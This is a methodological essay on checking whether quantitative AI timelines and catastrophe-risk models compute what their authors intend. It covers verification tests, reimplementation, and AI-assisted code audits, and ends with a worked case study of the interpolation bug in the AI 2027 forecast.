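# Checking that quantitative AI risk models compute what their authors intend

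## What it means for a risk model to compute what its authors intend

Quantitative AI risk models are computer programs and spreadsheets that turn assumptions about AI into numbers. Some give a date by which AI may reach a certain level of ability, and others give a probability that it will cause a catastrophe. The output is usually a wide range of possibilities, but readers tend to remember a single headline number, such as the median arrival year. People who doubt that number can dispute the assumptions behind it, or they can ask the narrower question of whether the model carries out the calculation its authors intended.

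Risk models sometimes contain implementation errors, or bugs, which are differences between what their authors meant to compute and what the code or spreadsheet computes. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a technical supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, contained an interpolation error that moved its forecast by about nine months.

How much the possibility of error matters depends partly on the size of the number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument,

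P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. In one example, that probability is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. For a moderately high estimate, the same correction is trivial, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. However, the correction is certain to be small only if a flaw is unlikely, and many AI forecasts come from new code that few people have read. A bug in such code can push a middling estimate up or down, and readers can't tell which from the published figure.

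### Forward models

A forward model draws its inputs from distributions that people have judged to be reasonable and computes an output, without fitting anything to data. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast contains a fairly simple one. It concerns the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The model extrapolates the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems.)

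The simplest version of the calculation starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about a month and a half of work, roughly 250 hours. That is a thousand times longer, or about ten doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches that length in 45 months. The full model also allows for growth that speeds up or slows down, AI's own contribution to research, and several other adjustments.

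The authors are uncertain about all of these inputs. Their 80% interval for the doubling time alone runs from 2.5 to 9 months, so ten doublings could take from 25 to 90 months. They therefore use Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws a random value for each uncertain input, computes and records an arrival date, then repeats the process with new draws. If the superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027 in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, the model's probability for that event is 30%.

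Most of the draws come from lognormal distributions. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. Such a quantity is never negative, and its distribution has a long tail of high values, which suits estimates that may be wrong by a factor of five or ten in either direction. Lifland and Jurkovic specify each distribution by its 80% interval, and the median is then the geometric mean of the two ends. For example, Lifland's interval for the time AI would need to become cheap and fast enough is 1 to 48 months, so the median is the square root of 1 × 48, or about 6.9 months.

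The mean of that distribution is about 22 months, much higher than the median, because occasional draws of many years pull it up. Fewer than a quarter of the draws exceed it. For a lognormal, the mean equals the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, here about 1.5. Either figure is a legitimate summary, but an author who intends the median and codes the mean has tripled the number. Timelines forecasters usually quote medians, which have the advantage that they can exist even if the event never happens in some of the runs.

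### Fitted models

A fitted model estimates its parameters from data. Suppose an AI agent attempts ten equally hard tasks and completes seven, and an analyst wants to estimate its underlying success rate, p. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for a given value of the parameter, in this case 120 × p⁷ × (1 − p)³. An agent with a 50% success rate would complete exactly seven tasks about 12% of the time, and one with a 70% success rate about 27% of the time. The likelihood is highest at 70%, so 70% is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

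A Bayesian analyst adds a prior, a distribution that describes her beliefs about p before seeing the data. She multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. This gives the posterior, the distribution that describes her beliefs about p given the data. If she initially considers every success rate equally plausible, the posterior peaks at 70% and has a mean of 67%. A prior concentrated around 50% would lower both figures.

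METR estimates time horizons by maximum likelihood, with no prior. According to METR (2026), each AI model attempts about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and the program finds the curve of success rate against task length that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. Until March 2026, the program also mistakenly included a penalty term.

Forward models often use the outputs of fitted models as inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic's extrapolation, for example, starts at 15 minutes, a value taken from METR's fit, so a mistake in the fit can pass into the forecast even if the forecasters' own code has no errors.

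### Verification and validation

Engineers who build simulations distinguish verification from validation. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) defines verification as determining whether an implementation accurately represents "the developer's conceptual description of the model" and its solution. Validation concerns how accurately the model represents the real world for the uses its developers intend. The paper borrows Roache's description of verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guide to quality assurance for the British government, makes a similar distinction. Verification checks that an analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, and validation checks that it is fit for its purpose.

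The specification is the statement, in words or equations, of what the model is meant to compute. In one branch of Lifland and Jurkovic's model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. A reviewer verifies that branch by checking that the code multiplies each doubling time by 0.9. Validating it would also require evidence that AI progress accelerates in roughly this way, because code that matches its specification can still be useless as a forecast.

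*Dense Stellar Systems as Laboratories for Fundamental Physics*, which is about simulating star clusters, recommends verifying a simulation before comparing it with observations. If an unverified simulation disagrees with the observations, nobody can tell whether the theory or the program is wrong. If it agrees, two mistakes may have cancelled out.

### Five kinds of error

Faults in a risk model can enter at several points between the world and the published page.

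| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption | The specification misdescribes the world | The authors assume steady progress, and a chip shortage halves the pace. |
| Wrong input value | The method is sound but a number that goes into it is off | The authors put the doubling time at four months when the true figure is seven. |
| Implementation error | The program departs from the specification | The authors mean four months, and the code treats the figure as four weeks. |
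| Numerical failure | The program follows the right steps but computes the answer too roughly | A simulation of 100 runs misses a one-in-a-thousand outcome, and the output is 0%. |
| Reporting error | The published text or figure does not match the code | The chart in the write-up comes from last month's version of the program. |

The boundaries are not always sharp. If the authors mistakenly believe that the doubling time is four months, the input value is wrong. If they believe it is seven months but somebody types a four, the mistake is better classed as an implementation error, because the program doesn't contain the number they meant. A reviewer can find the typing error by comparing the code with the write-up, but can find the mistaken belief only by looking at evidence about AI.

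Ord and colleagues use a coarser division into theory, model and calculation. Their category of calculation errors includes both slips, such as the confusion of units that led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, and the approximations introduced when a computer solves continuous equations in small steps. Separating the two helps with AI risk models because someone has to find and correct a unit error, while more computing often fixes a numerical failure.

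The numerical error in a Monte Carlo simulation is easy to estimate. If an event has probability p in the model and the program makes N independent runs, the random error in the estimated probability is typically about √(p(1 − p)/N). With a probability of 30% and 10,000 runs, that is less than half a percentage point, which hardly matters. But with a probability of one in a million, there is a 99% chance that the event never occurs in 10,000 runs. Fitted models can also fail numerically if the optimiser, the routine that searches for the best parameter values, stops before finding them.

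Verification covers implementation errors and numerical failures, while validation covers wrong assumptions and wrong input values. Both can miss reporting errors, because a reviewer may carefully check a correct program without comparing its output with the chart that readers see.

### Why results seldom expose the error

In fields with plentiful data, people can check a model partly by comparing its outputs with what later happened. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for American banks, calls this "outcomes analysis" and says it helps to evaluate expert judgement when a model relies heavily on it. A bank that predicts loan defaults soon learns how many of its borrowers defaulted, and it can repeat the comparison every year.

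AI risk models rely on expert judgement at least as heavily, and the outcomes they forecast have yet to occur. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both dates were still years away. A catastrophe would be an even worse test of a model, because it may happen only once and correcting the model afterwards would be of little use.

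Even when the date arrives, a single outcome is weak evidence about a distribution. Lifland's April 2025 forecast from the time-horizon model had a median of 2027 and an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. Arrival in any of those years would be compatible with the model, and the outcome would not reveal a bug that shifted the median by several months. Forecasters can check intermediate quantities sooner by comparing the time horizons METR measures for new AI models with their simulated paths. A poor match is a useful warning, but it could come from a bad assumption or input as easily as from a bug.

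There is also no accepted answer to compare the output with. In the same document, the more complex of the two models gave median arrival years of 2027, 2028 and 2032, depending on whose judgements were used as inputs. A programmer can check a sorting routine because they know what a sorted list looks like, but a forecaster has no such reference for an arrival year, so a wrong date can look reasonable. Bugs can go unnoticed even when the right answer is known. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in Java's standard libraries whose bug was found only after nine years, because only very large lists triggered it.

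### Recovering what the authors meant

When there are no outcomes to check a model against, a reviewer has to compare the program with its specification, and often there is no proper specification. Government Analysis Function guidance recommends that an analyst write one at the start and that the commissioner, the person who asked for the work, sign it off. A forecaster who chooses the question, writes the code and publishes the answer has no commissioner to insist on this.

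Reviewers usually have to infer the intended calculation from the write-up, and ordinary prose can describe more than one calculation. Suppose a write-up says that each doubling is "10% faster" than the last. The author may mean that each doubling takes 10% less time, or that the speed rises by 10%, which cuts the time by only about 9%. After ten doublings, an initial doubling time of 4.5 months falls to about 1.6 months on the first reading and 1.7 on the second. The gap is minor here, but in other formulas an equally small ambiguity can change the answer by years.

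*Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary (2021)* treats the text of a published simulation as its specification and argues that others can verify the model by rebuilding it from the text, without the original code. That works if the text specifies every step that affects the result. Otherwise, a careful rebuild may produce different results from the original even though both programs fit the description, and the difference alone cannot show which program matches the author's intention.

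The error in the *AI 2027* forecast raised this difficulty. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters called the calculation a bug because "it was different from Eli [Lifland]'s intentions". They conceded in a footnote that the original write-ups were too imprecise to prove this. Their best evidence was that the original code stored some parameters in a way that would have been strange if Lifland had intended what the program did.

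That clue deserves some weight because it predates the dispute. An author's later recollection deserves less because the author then knows how each reading affects the result. Here the correction pushed the forecast later, away from the year in the scenario's title, so the author is less likely to have misremembered in a convenient way. When neither the text nor the code contains such a clue and the authors do not comment, a reviewer can establish that the text and code disagree but not which of them is wrong.

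## How to test a model that only simulates forward

Most AI timelines and catastrophe models only simulate forward, so tests designed for Bayesian fitting, such as simulation-based calibration, do not apply to them. Reviewers can still learn a lot without knowing when advanced AI will arrive. They can sample the inputs, try cases whose answers they already know, and compare one run with another. They can also read the code or write a second version of it, but this takes longer.

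### Recovering the stated inputs

Suppose an author believes that the delay between two AI milestones follows a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 1 to 100 years. The delay should then have a 10% chance of being under 1 year and a 10% chance of being over 100. To draw from this distribution, the program needs σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. The median is 10 years, and in a normal distribution 10% of the probability lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so

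σ = ln(100/10) / 1.28 = 1.80.

But the code treats the range as a 90% interval and divides by 1.64, which gives a σ of 1.40. This mistake is easy to make because some sampling software defaults to a 90% interval.

| Quantity | Intended | Coded |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 years | 10 years |
| Chance of under 1 year | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of over 100 years | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | about 50 years | about 27 years |
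| Middle 80% of draws | 1 to 100 years | 1.7 to 60 years |

The median depends only on the two ends of the range, not on σ, so it matches what the author expected even when σ is wrong. To find the error, a reviewer can draw a large sample from the input alone and compute the 10th and 90th percentiles, which should be close to 1 and 100 but come out near 1.7 and 60. The reviewer has to learn from the write-up or the author that the range is an 80% interval. If she relies on the code for this, she will check the 5th and 95th percentiles and find nothing wrong.

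Comparing means also works if the reviewer separately calculates the intended mean, which is 50 years. It needs more draws because the intended distribution has a standard deviation of almost 250 years. The average of 100 draws is typically off by about 25 years, and the average of 10,000 by about 2.5.

The effect of the error depends on how the model uses the delay. If a catastrophe requires the second milestone to follow within a year of the first, the error halves the probability of catastrophe. It can also change the median of the final output. When a program draws two such delays independently and uses the longer one, the median is about 27 years with the intended distribution and 21 with the coded one.

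A program can mishandle correct inputs. *TECH-VER* (Büyükkaramikli, Rutten-van Mölken and colleagues, 2019), a checklist for health-economic models, describes a lymphoma model that drew each patient's time to death from a survival curve when the disease progressed. The program then drew a new time every month, as if the disease had just progressed, which exaggerated survival for every shape of curve except the exponential. Testing samples from the curve on their own would not have revealed the error, so the reviewer had to compare the simulated survival times with the curve they were supposed to follow. A timelines model that redraws a delay at every time step would have the same fault.

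### How many draws a test needs

These comparisons have to allow for random error. For a 1% risk, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is 0.14 percentage points with 5,000 draws, so about 95% of runs give an answer between 0.7% and 1.3%. With 1,000,000 draws, the standard error is 0.01 points. A bug that raises the risk from 1% to 1.1% is therefore too small to distinguish from random error in the smaller run, but it shifts the larger run's expected answer by ten standard errors.

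Detecting the interval error takes far fewer draws. With 1,000 draws, the share of delays under 1 year should be 10%, give or take about one percentage point, so a result near 5% is well outside that range. Taking more draws from the wrong distribution would estimate the 5% more precisely but wouldn't correct the error.

The other tests differ in what they can find, and several would miss the wrong interval altogether.

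| Test | What it can find | What it can miss | Finds the interval error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering stated quantiles | Wrong spread, unit or distribution in an input | Errors after the sampling step | Yes |
| Setting uncertainty to zero | Wrong formulas, units or order of steps | Errors in spread or correlation | No |
| Extreme inputs | Disconnected inputs, missing terms, crashes | Errors that vanish at the extremes | Rarely |
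| Relations between runs | Wrong signs, inputs in the wrong place | Effects with the right direction and the wrong size | No |
| Range checks | Impossible values | Plausible wrong values | No |
| Backcasting | Wrong growth rates or starting values | Errors in parts that matter only in the future | Rarely |
| Line-by-line review | Errors in code that no test run reaches | Anything the reviewer misunderstands | Sometimes |
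| Independent reimplementation | Differences between write-up and code | Mistakes that both programmers make | Usually |

### Cases with a known answer

Once a reviewer replaces every distribution with a single value, a forward model becomes an ordinary calculation that she can often do by hand. In the simple version of Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, ten doublings of 4.5 months each take 45 months. In the branch where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total should be

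4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1 = 29.3 months.

If a programmer mistakenly shortens the first doubling as well, the program gives 26.4 months. The three-month error is visible with fixed inputs, but nobody would notice it in a distribution that spans decades. Reviewers for NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the English health service, similarly found an error in a myeloma model. According to Büyükkaramikli and colleagues, the reviewers' rough estimate of weekly resource use differed sharply from the company's. The company had converted the annual figure into a weekly probability instead of dividing it by 52.

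The reviewer has to repeat the calculation for each branch, because central values may never trigger some of them. The result also won't necessarily equal the median of the full simulation. In the example with two delays, fixing both at their medians gives 10 years, but the correct median for whichever delay turns out longer is 27 years.

The correct output is also known for some extreme inputs. If the required time horizon equals the current one, the wait should be zero. In the branch with shrinking doublings, the total can never exceed 45 months, however long the required horizon, and forty doublings should take 44.3 months. With no shrinkage, ten doublings should also take 45 months, but the formula above then divides zero by zero, so a program that uses it may crash. In a catastrophe model that multiplies the probabilities of several necessary steps, setting any of them to zero should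 reduce the risk to zero. If it doesn't, the program is probably not using that input. Health economists run similar tests. For example, they set mortality to zero and check that no simulated patient dies.

### Relations between runs and limits within them

Often nobody knows the right output, but it is clear how two outputs should compare. If everything else stays the same, a later start should not give an earlier arrival date, and neither should a higher required horizon. Checks of this kind, which software engineers call metamorphic tests, are good at finding reversed signs and inputs used in the wrong formula. They do not catch the interval error, because a distribution that is too narrow still shifts in the right direction.

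Random noise can make a correct program fail the test. If two runs use different random numbers, the one with the later start may arrive slightly earlier by chance. Giving both runs the same random seed removes this problem, so the relation should hold in every simulated future, but only if the change doesn't alter the order in which the program uses its random numbers. The relation also has to follow from the specification. For example, faster research at one company need not bring every milestone forward in a model where faster research triggers regulation.

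Range checks test whether quantities within a single run have possible values. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, durations cannot be negative, and shares must add up to their total. Büyükkaramikli and colleagues report that the lymphoma model also produced negative numbers of patients moving between disease stages. A model built by a group of their students sampled overall survival and survival without progression independently, so in some runs more patients were alive without progression than were alive at all. The students' lecturers noticed only because the average cost in the full simulation was far from the cost with fixed inputs.

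A timelines model can also produce impossible runs if it draws the dates of two milestones independently when one must come before the other. The final chart may look normal, since a few impossible runs barely move the average. It is safer to have the program check every run and stop at the first impossible value, as the checklist also suggests.

### Backcasting

A backcast runs a forecasting model backwards, or starts it at an earlier date, to see whether it reproduces the known past. Ten doublings before Lifland and Jurkovic's starting point, the time horizon would have been about one second. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, that horizon falls 45 months before the starting point. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the earlier doublings were slower, and it falls 84 months before.

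A reviewer can compare either figure with the measured horizons of older AI models. If the program's second branch gives anything other than 84 months with these inputs fixed, the code is wrong. If it gives 84 but the historical record points to 60, the code may be correct and the assumption that doubling times shrink steadily may be wrong. A backcast therefore mixes verification with validation, and the reviewer needs the hand calculation to separate them.

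A good match between a backcast and the historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters usually know the past when they choose their parameters. A backcast also barely tests the parts of a model that had little effect in earlier years. For example, AI contributed little to AI research until recently, so a bug in the code for that contribution could leave the backcast unchanged and still move the forecast by years.

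Catastrophe models have even less history to reproduce. If a model implies a 10% chance per year of an event that has never happened, the probability of ten years without the event is about 35%, so their passing is no reason to reject the model. At 50% per year, the probability would be about one in a thousand, and the reviewer should suspect either the code or the assumptions.

### Reading the code

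Reviewing code line by line, or a spreadsheet cell by cell, can find errors in branches that no test run has reached, as well as errors whose effect on the output is too small or too plausible to notice. Büyükkaramikli and colleagues report that reviewers who checked a gastric cancer model this way found that it counted some hospital costs twice. The hospitalisation rates already included stays caused by side effects, and the program then added the cost of side effects separately, so the total was too high but still plausible.

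To find errors by reading the code, a reviewer has to know what each line should do. The interval error is a single constant, 1.64 instead of 1.28, and a reviewer who doesn't recognise the two numbers will miss it. If the error comes from a software default, the line contains no wrong number to notice. Reading the code works best alongside the other tests, because their results can help the reviewer decide which lines to check closely.

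### Rebuilding the model from the write-up

An independent reimplementation, in which a second programmer works only from the write-up, tests the description as well as the code. The clearest experience with this method comes from agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. He (2026), in *VISA*, reviews attempts to replicate such models and concludes that readers routinely build different models from the same documentation, often because it leaves out the order in which events happen. But *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) cites an effort that at least partly replicated 15 of 18 models.

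When two programs disagree, the difference can be traced to its source. Agreement is harder to interpret. It would be very strong evidence that both programs are correct if programmers made mistakes independently, since two unrelated mistakes would seldom produce the same wrong answer. Engineers once hoped to build reliable systems on this assumption through N-version programming, which runs several versions of a program and uses the answer most of them give.

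*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of the independence assumption. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters then ran every version on one million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

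Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Different people made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, and the experimenters did not think that an ambiguous specification caused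 either of these errors. The experiment covered versions of a single small program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result holds for all software.

AI coding agents show a similar pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, 48 of which passed the initial tests. Several failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many versions computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the model or the programming language did not reliably prevent this mistake.

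Majority voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues applied it to every possible group of three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad version, which accounted for more than half of all failures by individual versions. Voting could not remove mistakes that two members of a group shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

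One careful reimplementation of a risk model is worth having, but several that agree are weaker evidence than they appear, because different programmers can make the same mistake. Two programmers may both confuse the median of a lognormal with its mean. If the write-up says only that a delay has a "range of 1 to 100 years", both may wrongly assume a 90% interval. The comparison should include the inputs and the tails, because two programs can agree on the median even when one has the wrong spread.

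### Checklists from health economics

Health economists have organised these tests because governments use their models to decide which treatments to pay for. The TECH-VER checklist covers a model's inputs, the events it simulates, its results and its uncertainty analysis, followed by overall checks. For each of the four parts, the reviewer compares the model with its documentation and then runs black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs. She reads the code for the most important calculations and wherever a test gives a surprising result. She rebuilds a calculation only if reading the code doesn't explain the problem or the code is too hard to follow.

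This order saves time on large spreadsheets. Büyükkaramikli and colleagues developed the list by running the black-box tests on real models, then reading each model cell by cell and adding tests for errors the list had missed. One item asks the reviewer to compare the average of the sampled values with the input's point estimate. This would catch the interval error if the point estimate were the intended mean, but comparing medians would not. Many AI forecasting programs are only a few hundred lines long, so reviewers have less reason to limit how much of the code they read.

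Even in health economics, only 8 of the 30 checklists reviewed in *Technical Validation of Health Economic Models* (Tokarz, Szende and Veljanoska, 2025) addressed whether the calculations were technically correct. The paper's own extended checklist has 130 tests, each with an expected outcome. A forecaster could use that format and publish the tests and results with the code.

### Using AI to audit model code

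Language models can already do part of this work. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 of them on 92 real discrepancies between scientific papers, mostly about AI, and their code. The best two found 46.7%. False alarms were a smaller problem. When the researchers checked one sample by hand, 94% of the discrepancies Gemini 2.5 Pro had reported were real. The hardest cases were steps in the code that the paper didn't mention. The benchmark would cover a mismatch such as an 80% interval coded as 90%, but it excludes bugs unrelated to the paper's description, some of which a forecaster also needs to find.

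Later results on the same data are much better. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent using GPT-5.4 detected 58.7% of the discrepancies. They then built a system in which some agents look for each of the paper's claims in the code, and others look for each important step of the code in the paper. It detected 80.4%, and about 94% of its reports were correct. Searching in both directions matters for risk models because an undocumented adjustment can affect the result as much as a wrong formula.

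AI can also help rebuild models. One method describes agent-based models in eight structured tables and uses a language model to turn the tables into code. It reproduced two existing models in a different programming language. The tables leave less room for interpretation than prose, but if the same language model also fills them in, any misreading it makes may end up in the new program.

In health economics, AI agents have begun to run the standard tests. *A Structured AI Code-Review Framework for Validating R-Based Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes how the coding agent Claude Code runs a model under conditions such as no treatment effect or extreme probabilities, and checks that the number of patients stays constant. How researchers set up the AI makes a large difference. In *Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent?* (2026), only 31% of the errors reported by an ordinary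 language model were real, compared with 85% for an agent built for the task. The agent took about two hours per model and did better than human experts, who worked under a time limit.

Some of this evidence comes from errors that researchers planted. In *Why Are HTA Reviewers Still Hunting for Coding Errors?* (2026), 94% of an agent's reports were correct and it missed only one problem, a judgement about whether a result was plausible. But the test used a single simulated model, and planted errors may be easier to find than mistakes an author made without noticing. A clean report is harder still to assess. *AI-Driven ISPOR-SMDM Validation of an Excel-Based Cost-Effectiveness Model* describes a 65-minute AI review of a spreadsheet with 1,360 formulas, in which all 25 of the spreadsheet's built-in checks passed. The spreadsheet may have been correct, or it may have contained errors that those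 checks could not find.

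## AI 2027: a wrong interpolation that moved the forecast by nine months

Most of the tests in the previous section would have missed the error in the *AI 2027* forecast, because the faulty formula gave the right values at the beginning and end of each simulated future and the arrival dates looked reasonable. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal found the error by running the model backwards, and described it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025, two months after the forecast was published. The physicist had read the code, about 300 lines long, in their spare time.

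### From a 15-minute horizon to an arrival date

The error is easiest to follow in the simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two published models, which extends the trend in time horizons. Every run starts from the 15-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025. The program also takes as input the horizon at which an AI counts as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half of work, but Lifland's was ten working years, or 20,000 hours. Lifland thought that real projects at an AI company required a horizon of about six months, and he raised the figure because METR's tasks and human testers set an easier standard.

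Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes 16.3 doublings. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the program randomly selects one of three patterns for the pace of later doublings.

| Later doublings | Lifland's probability | Months of progress needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 45% | 73 |
| Each 10% shorter than the last | 45% | 37 |
| Each 10% longer than the last | 10% | 168 |

The program adds about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough. With all the inputs varying, the median requirement is roughly 60 months.

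These are months of progress at the pace of 2024, and in the model, progress speeds up as AI helps with AI research. The progress multiplier is the rate at which researchers improve their algorithms with AI's help, divided by the rate without it. Its median is about 1.1 at the start of the simulation. This comes from Jurkovic's guess that AI assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, a range whose geometric mean is about 9.5%. When a superhuman coder arrives, the median is 8.5 in Lifland's version and 5.5 in Jurkovic's.

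In the model, half of the progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, so the overall pace is the average of the multiplier and 1. On the first day, the simulation completes (1.1 + 1)/2 = 1.05 days of progress. It then updates the multiplier according to the share of the total completed, and repeats this each day until it has covered the whole requirement. Finally, it subtracts about a month, because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

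### The wrong interpolation

The two ends of the multiplier's path are inputs, but the program needs a rule for the values in between. With x for the share of progress completed, the published code used

multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)ˣ.

Lifland had meant to use

multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)ˣ.

Both rules interpolate in log space, so some quantity grows by the same percentage with every step of progress. That quantity is the whole multiplier in the published code, but it was meant to be the multiplier minus one, which is the speed-up that AI adds.

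| Share of progress completed | Published rule | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (before the start) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Lifland based the intended rule on the intuition that doubling the speed-up is about equally hard wherever it starts. If 60 months of progress separate the two ends of the interpolation, going from a 10% speed-up to 20% takes nearly ten months of progress, and so does going from 100% to 200%. Under the published rule, the first step takes less than three months and the second about twelve. The bug therefore made the speed-up from AI grow much too quickly in the early years, when it was still small.

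The program stored the speed-ups, 0.1 and 7.5, and should have interpolated between them and then added one to the result. Instead, it added one to each before interpolating. A reviewer who checked only the stored inputs, or the multiplier at the start and the end, would have found the expected numbers.

### The effect on the arrival date

With every input fixed, the effect of the bug is simple enough to calculate by hand. If the pace of progress is the average of the multiplier and 1, each small step of progress takes a time proportional to 2/(1 + multiplier). Adding up these times over 60 months of progress gives

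published rule: 120 × (1 − ln(9.5/2.1) / ln(8.5/1.1)) = 31.4 months

intended rule: 60 × (1 − ln(4.75/1.05) / ln 75) = 39.0 months.

Without any help from AI, the same progress would take 60 months. AI help shortens this by 21 months under the intended rule and by 29 months under the published rule, so the bug brings the arrival date forward by about eight months. More than half of the difference comes from the first half of the progress, because most of the simulated time passes there.

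Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error made the full simulation's median about nine months too early. The published median was August 2027, so the corrected one would be about May 2028. The hand calculation, which counts from April 2025 and subtracts a month for unreleased models, agrees reasonably well. It gives October 2027 under the published rule and May 2028 under the intended one.

An exact match would be a coincidence, because the effect depends on how much progress a run requires. With the four months for cost and speed included, the effect is about five months in the branch with shrinking doublings and ten months in the branch with constant ones. The simulation mixes these branches, draws the other inputs at random and slows progress after about 2029. The effect also depends on the final multiplier, and Lifland's is high. With Jurkovic's 5.5, the hand calculation gives 36 months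 under the published rule and 42 under the intended one, a difference of six months.

Fixing every input at its median is risky in some models, as the example with two delays showed. In this case, the forecasters checked the shortcut and found that it changes the arrival date very little.

### What the backcast revealed

titotal reversed the direction of time in the simulation and plotted how fast research would have been going in earlier years. With Jurkovic's inputs, the pace in 2022 came out at about 0.6. This contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%, since it implied a much larger acceleration in about three years. It also made no sense on the model's own terms. The multiplier compares research with AI's help to research without it, so a value below 1 would mean that early AI tools had held researchers back.

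In the 60-month example, the published rule gives a multiplier below 1 less than three months of progress before the starting date. Further back, the multiplier falls towards zero, so the overall pace falls towards half the 2024 level. Under the intended rule, the speed-up shrinks towards zero instead, so the multiplier approaches 1 and never drops below it.

titotal had found the right equation but did not call it a coding error. The critic's explanation was that the forecasters had set the current multiplier to 1.1 and assumed that this would make the model match their beliefs. For the published rule to pass through 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the multiplier at the arrival of a superhuman coder would have to be only about 1.17. titotal concluded that the equation itself was unjustified. In the terms used here, the critic had diagnosed a wrong assumption, while the forecasters later classed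 the same line of code as an implementation error because it was not what Lifland had intended.

An outsider could hardly have known this, because in the write-up online in October 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic still wrote only that the pace rises "exponentially from the starting rate to the ending rate". The published code does more or less that. A second programmer who rebuilt the model from that sentence would probably have interpolated the whole multiplier too, and both programs would have produced the same wrong answer. The forecasters did not give both formulas in the write-up until they added a correction in December 2025.

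The forecasters did not recognise the bug immediately. Their first reply, a comment posted soon after the critique appeared, acknowledged several other mistakes. They had not looked closely at the part about research speed, and thought the overall effect of the speed-ups seemed reasonable. Other readers had missed it too. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger who had also experimented with the simulation recalls switching off the branch with shrinking doublings because they distrusted it, but not spotting many of the issues that titotal found.

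After correcting the code, the forecasters repeated the backcast. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that they collected six people's estimates of the multiplier for older AI models before looking at the new result. The corrected curve stayed within the estimates' range of uncertainty, though it did not match them exactly. The estimates are judgements, and all six people had ties to the project, so the comparison tests whether the model matches its authors' beliefs. That is the right test for an implementation error, but it provides little evidence about whether the beliefs are true.

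A backcast of time horizons would have been a less reliable check on its own. The median doubling time of 4.5 months is shorter than the long-run trend of about seven months, so extending it backwards should give horizons that are too short for the oldest AI models. In the branch with constant doublings, the bug hid this problem by making past research appear much slower, which lengthened each doubling in calendar time and made the curve match the early data fairly well. Someone who checked only that branch could have missed both problems because they offset each other. Fixing the bug made the fit to the three earliest points worse.

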